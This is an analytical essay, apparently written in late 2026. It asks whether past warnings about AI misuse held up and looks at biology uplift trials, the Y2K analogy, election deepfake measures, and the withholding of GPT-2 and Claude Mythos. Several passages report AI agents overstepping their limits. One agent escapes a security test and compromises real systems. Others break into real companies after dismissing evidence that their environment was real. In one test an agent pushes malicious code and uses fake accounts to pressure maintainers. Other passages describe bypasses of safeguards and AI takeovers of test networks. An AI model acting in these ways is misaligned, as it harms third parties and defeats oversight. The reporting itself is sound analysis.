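The exercise for Mythos 5.2 that November had the same strengths and weaknesses. In Anthropic's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model did not cross Anthropic's higher danger threshold, but complained, fairly, that the company had not explained what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in time.

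### Novices or trained people

Researchers disagree about which of these groups to test. The argument for testing novices is that few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, so the number of potential attackers would grow enormously if AI gave those skills to ordinary students. Novices are also easier to recruit, and everyone agrees on what counts as success on a standard task.

The argument for testing trained people is that they need less help. A model could help a biologist with the two or three steps they didn't know long before it could guide a complete beginner through every step. On this view, a trial with novices would reveal the danger too late. Trained people can also recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic observed in September that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward, as many of Active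 Site's novices did.

The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts improved more than students, though neither gain was significant. Experts who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic reported that it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field. In a small 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists who used AI to assess an unfamiliar threat did slightly worse than those without it, because the models made things up.

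The answer also depends on how many people at each skill level want to attack, which no trial measures. If 99 novices each had a 0.1% chance of success and one trained biologist had a 10% chance, the novices as a group and the biologist would each account for about 0.1 expected successes. Tripling either the novices' chances or the biologist's would then add about 0.2. The novices' share of the expected successes before any such increase would be about 91% if there were 999 of them and about 8% if there were nine.

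Since nobody knows those numbers, it makes sense to test both novices and experts, but the published laboratory trials have used novices. Righetti has called for trials with experts to begin now, while acknowledging that they will be much harder. Experts are scarce and busy, their skill varies widely, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. For now, there is only indirect evidence of how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a great deal but that it helped them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

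## Warnings that may have prevented the harm

A warning can look false because people acted on it. If a company hears that its chatbot might help someone make a weapon, adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the safeguards may be the reason. But almost every prominent warning prompts some precaution, so its defenders can always say that the precaution worked. After the year-2000 computer bug did little damage, the Australian economist John Quiggin complained in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that the absence of serious problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program", meaning the repairs.

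A quiet year after a precaution is weak evidence either way. Suppose a town gives a flood warning an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, the river will certainly rise above the old levee, and a new levee would hold back four such floods in five. If it is unsound, there will be no flood at all. After the town builds the new levee and has a dry year, the probability that the warning was sound is

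(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%,

or slightly less than before. Critics can't say that the dry year refuted the warning, and defenders can't say that it proved them right. A second town on the same stretch of river that kept its old levee would tell us much more. If it stayed dry too, then on these assumptions the warning was unsound.

Anyone who says a warning averted a harm should be able to name a specific step, show that people took it because of the warning, and explain how it could have stopped the harm. They also need a comparison case where nobody took the step and the harm happened or at least came closer to happening. Without such a case, it remains unclear whether the warning averted the harm. If the comparison case turned out just as well, the step deserves no credit. The signatories of the pause letter can't use this defence, because the laboratories did not pause.

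*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes an unusually clear example of a warning preventing harm from a 1999 report. Two aluminium plants ran the same control software, which could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. On 31 December 1996 the software shut down the first plant and damaged equipment there. Staff at the sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand and avoid the shutdown.

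### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that power grids, banks and air traffic control would fail together when 1999 ended. Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion on checks and repairs, though Thomas admits there is little evidence for this estimate. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported hundreds of faults after the date changed but no serious disruption.

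The repairs easily meet the first three conditions, because engineers tested for the fault and found it. When a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Thomas led the consultancy Deloitte's international year-2000 business, so he is defending work he helped to sell, but these examples are test results rather than forecasts.

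At least one fault that was missed did harm. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a Down's syndrome risk test. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

The comparison cases give the warnings much less support. In September 1999, the Senate committee was particularly concerned about Y2K breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Five months later, the committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

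Quiggin based his case on countries and businesses that had done little to prepare for the Y2K bug. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe had almost ignored it, and surveys had found many American small businesses unprepared. None of them suffered anything like the predicted damage. Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some relatively minor problems but that most of the money was wasted. He thought most organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, as they do with other software errors.

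He also argued that people could have known this before the end of 1999. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about the bug, estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing that year, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000. This argument works well against a general collapse. If 20 critical failures had been due, each with an independent 35% chance of occurring in 1999, about seven should have appeared that year, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 5,500. But if only five had been due, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would have been about 12%, so a handful of dangerous faults could still have remained.

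Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy was better prepared than it looked. Before Quiggin's paper appeared, Umpleby (2001) had reported in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities to protect their own operations, and that apparently nobody had told the government. When Italy's coordinator finally asked the utilities about their progress, they answered, "It's been fixed." Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 on the problem per telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems), Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy therefore doesn't show what would have happened with no effort, since it spent about half as much per line as the United States.

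Late starters also had an easier job because early starters had published lists of faulty equipment, and better tools had cut the price of repairing business software from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Quiggin answered that, in that case, Australia should have copied Italy and waited. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults and develop the tools.

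Another reply, from The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*, is that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepted that this might explain the lack of trouble in very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that the bug should have been more common in countries with older computers. Some trouble abroad may also have gone unreported, though nobody could have hidden a national power failure. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

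These replies explain less about small businesses, which had no multinational checking their systems, although some would have received corrected software from suppliers. In surveys taken before 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had faults related to the bug, but the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin reasonably took this as evidence that firms could fix most faults as they arose.

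But that strategy works only if somebody notices the fault. Shop staff see at once that a card machine has stopped working, but the hospitals' system kept producing results that looked normal, and people discovered the mistake only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Quiggin had made an exception for a few critical systems, and he still held that view in *Y2K*, about 25 years after the scare. A software engineer replied that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin answered that such cases confirmed his point, since he had never opposed repairs to systems that relied on correct dates.

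People could sincerely disagree about whether the checking was wasteful, because most checks found nothing. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. But a faulty controller could leave food undercooked, and Kraft could not have known which ones to repair without checking.

One important forecast was wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts and pumps, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the gap, because the tests showed that far fewer chips were vulnerable than expected.

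The year-2000 warnings were therefore partly right. Test results show that engineers averted failures in particular reactors, factories and hospitals. But the prediction that whole economies would collapse without a huge effort was probably wrong, since places that made much smaller efforts were fine. Quiggin noted that hardly anyone had a reason to find out which parts of the work had been necessary. Managers risked blame or a lawsuit if they argued for spending less and something broke, but they risked nothing by spending too much. The Australian government's final report on a national effort estimated at A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

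### Measures to protect the 2024 elections

Eric Schmidt said that the 2024 elections would be a mess because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material. The companies then promised to do more, so a defender of his warning could say that it had worked.

The main promise was the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), which technology companies announced on 16 February that year. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were among the 27 signatories. Their eight commitments included developing ways to label AI-made material, detecting deceptive fakes on their platforms and telling the public what they had done. Fear of deepfakes clearly prompted the accord, so it meets the second condition.

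It is harder to show that the accord could have stopped much. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* called the commitments vague and noted that none was binding. A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, examined what the companies said they had done. Only 12 of the 27 companies responded to the center. Across three opportunities to report, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. The center had to rely on the companies' own accounts because the accord provided for no outside audit or agreed measure of progress.

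In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a fuller case that the companies had helped. He credited Anthropic and OpenAI with restricting political uses of their models, watching for abuse and sending voters to reliable sources. He relied largely on the companies' own reports. Anthropic found that fewer than 1% of conversations with Claude touched on elections, and that only a small proportion of users seeking election information tried to break its rules. That could mean the rules discouraged people, but it could equally mean that few people wanted to use Claude to deceive voters. Anthropic also didn't tighten its rules until about halfway through 2024.

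The best available comparison is with elections held before the accord. The Alan Turing Institute's May 2024 count covered elections since January 2023 and found few signs of AI interference. The accord existed for only about the last three of those 16 months, so it cannot be why fakes were already scarce. Some companies had earlier rules of their own, which might have helped. But propagandists in 2024 could also use ordinary editing software, and often did, so a chatbot's refusal would not have stopped them.

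The US government's ruling on AI voices came too late to prevent the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued it on 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls. The ruling confirmed that an existing law on unwanted calls covered AI-generated voices, as the law firm Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains. Steve Kramer's $6 million fine for the calls did not depend on the ruling either. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him for transmitting false caller ID, which a 2009 law forbids regardless of what the caller says. Kramer had made 9,581 calls appear to come from a number linked to the campaign for Biden, and would have broken that law even if he had hired a human impersonator.

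The ruling and the fine may have discouraged imitators, since Kramer's recording cost only $150 and the fine was in the millions. But a jury later acquitted him of all the state charges (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The ruling also applied to the whole country at once, so there is no state without it to compare against.

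State laws could provide a better test. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported that 29 states had laws on election deepfakes in effect that August, while courts had permanently blocked those of California and Hawaii. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set number of days before elections, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. These laws probably prevented little harm in 2024, since Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* called the 2026 midterms their "first major test".

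Researchers could now compare the 29 states with the other 21. The Wesleyan Media Project found that most AI-made campaign videos carried no disclosure. This suggests that compliance was poor, but the finding does not separate states that required disclosure from those that didn't. Even if labelling clearly differed between the two groups, that would not show that the laws had protected voters, because a label may not change what people believe.

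There is thus no good evidence that the accord, the ruling or the state laws changed the outcome in 2024, and Schmidt's forecast remains wrong. The Brennan Center did not claim that these measures had changed it. It acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing a major result, but insisted that the threat was "far from overstated" because worse was likely to come. That is a new forecast, and the lack of major disruption in 2024 does not support it.

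### Guarded models and downloadable ones

Withholding GPT-2 does not explain why the predicted harm failed to appear. Outsiders published a replica within about six months, so the delay could have prevented misuse only during that time. No major misuse has come to light in the years since, when the model has been publicly available.

The biological safeguards are a more serious candidate. Dario Amodei had warned in 2023 that, without appropriate guardrails, AI might supply the missing knowledge for a biological attack within two to three years. On 22 May 2025 his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Separate AI models check what users ask and what Claude writes, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security to make the model's weights harder to steal. It could no longer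 rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these measures, though it had not established that it was.

OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as having "high" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. Anthropic kept its stronger safeguards for later models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

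Both companies took these specific steps because of the danger that Amodei and others had described. It is less certain whether the steps could stop an attacker. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting past the models' normal safeguards. This shows that safeguards are not guaranteed to work, but it does not show that Anthropic's filters fail where the danger is greatest, because those filters target a fairly narrow set of requests.

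The safeguards may also have had little to prevent in 2025. Active Site switched off the filters for its laboratory trial that summer, and novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. If AI gave novices so little practical help even without filters, the safeguards are unlikely to have prevented many amateur attacks. The trial did not test trained biologists, who might have needed only one or two pieces of advice.

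Open-weight models are the natural comparison, because anyone can download one, train away its refusals and run it without the company's filters. In February 2025 Amodei said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous biological information, though he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet. Before OpenAI published its own open-weight models that August, its staff trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at harmful biology and judged that even this version fell short of the "high" level.

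By late 2026 the best open-weight models were more capable in general than the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had first guarded in 2025. If people use these open models for years without an attack, it will become harder to argue that the filters on Opus 4 were preventing one. But it would take a very long time to learn from attacks alone whether the filters mattered. If unguarded models led to one successful attack every 50 years on average, and safeguards cut this to one every 100 years, the chance of 20 years without an attack would be about 67% without safeguards and 82% with them. Twenty years without an attack would therefore barely help us tell whether the safeguards had halved the danger or done nothing.

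Unlike the comparison of the two aluminium plants, this one is also flawed because attackers can switch models. Someone whom Claude refuses can try an open-weight model instead. A safeguard on the most capable model therefore protects people mainly until a downloadable model can give the same help. That delay could be valuable if governments and companies use it, for instance to check orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, but delaying an attack achieves less than preventing it.

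Whether these safeguards averted an attack is still unknown. Researchers could learn more by adding a third group to the usual uplift trial, so that one group uses a guarded model, another uses the same model without safeguards, and the third has only the internet. The safeguards would be removing dangerous help if the unguarded group did much better than the other two, but not if the guarded group did just as well as the unguarded one. Active Site and Anthropic both removed the safeguards for their trials, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't test how well its safeguards work.

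## The GPT-2 comparison applied to Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million of free use. Critics at once compared the decision to the withholding of GPT-2 seven years earlier, which had involved some of the same people. They had a point about the publicity and the money, but the comparison fails on the evidence, because outsiders soon confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed about the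 model.

### What Anthropic wrote in April

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but added in the same sentence that its "eventual goal" was to let customers use models of this class safely and at scale. It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky model before using them on models of this class. In the system card, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, had not required the decision, and that it still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

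Scientific American reported in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that the company "says Mythos is too dangerous to release publicly". Neither the announcement nor the system card's account of the decision contains that phrase. But it is a much fairer paraphrase than it was in 2019, when OpenAI admitted it was unsure whether withholding GPT-2 was right. Anthropic did think that releasing Mythos Preview with the safeguards it then had would be dangerous. The headlines left out the safeguards, which made the company look two months later as if it had changed its mind.

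Some commentators went well beyond anything Anthropic had written. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quoted the columnist Thomas Friedman, who announced that "superintelligent A.I." was arriving early. Friedman thought that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group could hack any major infrastructure system.

Anthropic itself warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", but gave no date or probability. Its one forecast without a "could" was that it would "not be long" before other developers had models with the same abilities.

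### The case that the alarm was false

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent AI Now Institute, complained that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, recommended her argument and bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". Anthropic's researchers partly conceded her point in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the team could not describe them, which made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

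On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale under the name Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treated the release as conclusive, arguing that the world had not ended and that a model that was too dangerous in April was suddenly available to anyone who could pay. He said that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had been following the same strategy of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years, noting that all three had signed the GPT-2 announcement before they helped to found Anthropic.

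Alberto (2026) argued in *Kayfable* that AI companies always keep their best models to themselves for a while, so Anthropic could have held Mythos back without telling anyone. Alberto concluded that it made a fuss to get the US government's attention. But Anthropic could not have asked dozens of organisations to repair their software without the news getting out, and Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March after a leak.

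The main reply to Marcus is that the public did not get the model Anthropic had withheld. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable user asked for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had described roughly this arrangement in April as its eventual goal. Marcus mentioned the guardrails, but said only that the company had "tacked" them on. He did not show that they were useless or unnecessary, and his argument depends on one or the other being true.

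On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials apparently knew of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic thought the demonstration of the bypass had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. The government relaxed the order at the end of June, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

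Anthropic spent those weeks insisting that officials were exaggerating the danger, which a company that only wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to do. Alberto's answer was that Anthropic gained sympathy by looking persecuted. But if Anthropic benefits both from raising the alarm and from playing it down, nothing it does can count for or against the theory.

A better criticism of the June release is that it came too soon, because 63 days is not long to repair the world's software. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cited Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch a critical flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before. That figure covers only flaws that somebody has already found and reported.

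### What outsiders could check

In 2019 OpenAI's evidence of danger was mostly text samples, and researchers complained that journalists had seen the full model while researchers had not. In April 2026 Anthropic named specific software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The developers had already fixed both, so anyone with the skill could examine them.

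The claim that the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws was harder to check. Human reviewers had read 198 of the model's reports, according to Carlini and colleagues. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic paid these reviewers and sent them the reports it considered most serious, so the rest may be less reliable. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the report, which acts as a digital fingerprint. Once the full report appears, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. A match rules out inventing the evidence afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw was important.

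Partners and government testers were able to use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Several partners sell security products, so they had some interest in a frightening result, but people without that interest had also noticed a change. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-written reports of flaws had been laughably bad until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Simon Willison, who had written about GPT-2's fifth anniversary, said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

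The most careful outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic's own comparison on the web browser Firefox also showed an improvement in exploitation. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

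Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a major advance in finding software flaws. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million of usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

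Khlaaf and Marcus were therefore partly right. "Not as bad as they say" reasonably describes the model's advantage in finding flaws, but the jump in its ability to exploit them was real, and that matters more to an attacker. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that many of his colleagues thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected". That criticizes how dramatically the warning was presented, but the danger is no smaller for having been expected. Before the announcement, security executives such as Kevin Mandia and Alex Stamos had described the same trend in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026).

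### Copies, money and what the delay was for

GPT-2 was easy to copy, and outsiders published a replica within about six months. Nobody could have rebuilt Mythos Preview for $50,000, but Anthropic's lead did not last much longer. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview, though well behind the version Anthropic gave its partners. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Epoch AI's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, implies that downloadable models were by then about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. So Anthropic's forecast that these abilities would soon spread was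 correct.

The two delays were similar in length, but the Claude Mythos delay was much more useful because software flaws can be fixed. If a partner fixed a flaw in May, a criminal with an equally good model could not exploit it in October. While OpenAI withheld GPT-2, researchers could study the problem, but they could not fix the weaknesses that let generated text mislead readers.

The critics' strongest argument concerns Anthropic's commercial interest. OpenAI had no product on sale in February 2019, whereas Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos Preview once the free usage ran out, at five times the price per token of the standard Opus model. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell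 shares. A reputation for building the most powerful models presumably helped the share sale. But Anthropic also went without two months of public sales of its best product, and nobody outside the company can say which effect was larger.

The comparison also fails because the two companies released their models differently. OpenAI eventually published everything, and the years without major misuse since then are good evidence that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Anthropic has never offered a Mythos model to the general public without safeguards. In October it still limited the most advanced hacking abilities to security professionals who had qualified for one of three levels of access. Events since June are therefore evidence about Fable 5 with its safeguards. They can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

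### Tests from April to December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. It gives a model initial access to a network and measures how far the model gets without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
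| By June | Cooling Tower: industrial | Claude Mythos Preview, stronger version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy: hardened | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The first result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no defenders or alarms. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

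Part of that objection no longer applied by December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes tests on AISI's newest network, which AISI had hardened without deliberately leaving a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI acknowledged that the conditions still favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

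In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how Mythos Preview and one researcher also found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The discovery did no damage because nobody was using HAWK yet, and it may have prevented damage later.

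Other evidence came from accidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) called this a sign that AI was already fuelling the threat experts had feared. Two weeks later, Rozen and Alper (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three companies' systems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

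In a separate AISI test that July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers to accept it. They refused, and AISI reported no real-world harm.

These incidents refute the objection that the models succeed only in artificial networks. But Anthropic had warned in April of a different harm, that attackers would misuse such a model. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have prevented a mistake in a developer's own laboratory.

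### Whether criminals followed

Criminals used AI for serious attacks in 2026, but no major crime is publicly known to have depended on Mythos Preview or Fable 5.

Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, described a hacking campaign from late September to early October in which the hacker used an AI agent built for testing defences. Around the same time, AI also helped researchers find two flaws, about ten years old, in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Attackers exploited the flaws before everyone had patched them. The US cybersecurity agency first said it had seen no attacks using them, but five days later it listed them as actively exploited.

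In November several large American systems failed within six days, including Microsoft 365 and the network that controls air traffic. *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026) blamed AI in part. Marcus called his forecast of the largest cyberattack in history "largely correct", though he admitted getting the year wrong. Five months earlier, he had mocked Anthropic for causing a panic, although he had long warned about badly written AI code and poorly controlled agents. He did not say which attack was the largest in history, as he would have to do to show that his forecast was wrong only about the date.

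The outages are poor evidence for him. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that no company or agency had called any of them an attack, and that most happened while somebody was changing or repairing something. AI's success at finding flaws could have caused outages indirectly by prompting hurried patching, but nobody has shown that it did. Criminals did break into websites used by hundreds of organisations that month to steal visitors' card details. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investigators had not definitely linked the recent disruption to AI.

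The wider statistics show many more known flaws but not a matching rise in danger. By 13 November, the year's count of published flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025, but the number urgent enough to need immediate patching had hardly grown. Attackers did get faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This worrying trend began before Fable 5 was on sale, and these figures do not separate AI's share from other causes.

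It is too early to judge Anthropic's statement that the fallout "could be severe". That depended on attackers getting models of this quality without safeguards, and if Epoch AI's October estimate is right, they have had them for only a month or two.

### The cybersecurity warning of 2023

Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, best known for its passage on biology, also named cybersecurity among the likely misuses of AI in the next two to three years. This part of the testimony held up well. Mythos Preview and the first complete takeover of AISI's test network both came in April 2026, three months before that period ended. People had also used Claude to commit fraud, try to write malware and steal data from the Mexican government.

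Amodei deserves more credit for the timing than for the subject. Criminals eventually adopt most new software, and cybercrime was already costing perhaps $500 billion a year by Anthropic's estimate, so some misuse was close to certain. In 2023 it was much less obvious that a model would be attacking whole networks within three years. Even the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' exercises, according to AISI. If Amodei's listeners understood him to mean destruction on a national scale, that had not happened by July 2026. The outages that November would have been too late to count even if attackers had caused them.

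The same testimony's claims about biology held up less well over the same three years, probably because experiments in biology are slower to run. A model can run an exploit on a computer, see at once whether it worked and try again thousands of times, but somebody has to carry out a biology experiment by hand and wait days or weeks for the result.

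## Whether failed warnings are a reason to discount new ones

Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony contained a good forecast about hacking and a weaker one about biology, so both critics and defenders can cite it. They disagree about how much such a record should change anyone's opinion of the next warning. Failed warnings do justify a discount, but a smaller one than most critics apply. It should apply mainly to the people who made the failed forecasts and to the kind of claim they got wrong.

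### The argument in full

Critics seldom spell their argument out. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, has a typical short version under the headline, which says that people in the AI industry "are not gurus" and have mostly predicted wrongly. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety experts forecast certain harms.
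2. Those harms did not occur.
3. The same people, or people using the same methods, are issuing today's warnings.
4. Today's warnings therefore deserve less weight than they would otherwise get.

The principle is sound, since we judge weather forecasters the same way, but all three premises are open to dispute.

Defenders answer the first by pointing out that many of the famous warnings were precautions or conditional statements. In December 2024 one defender asked on social media for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already agreed with the defender.

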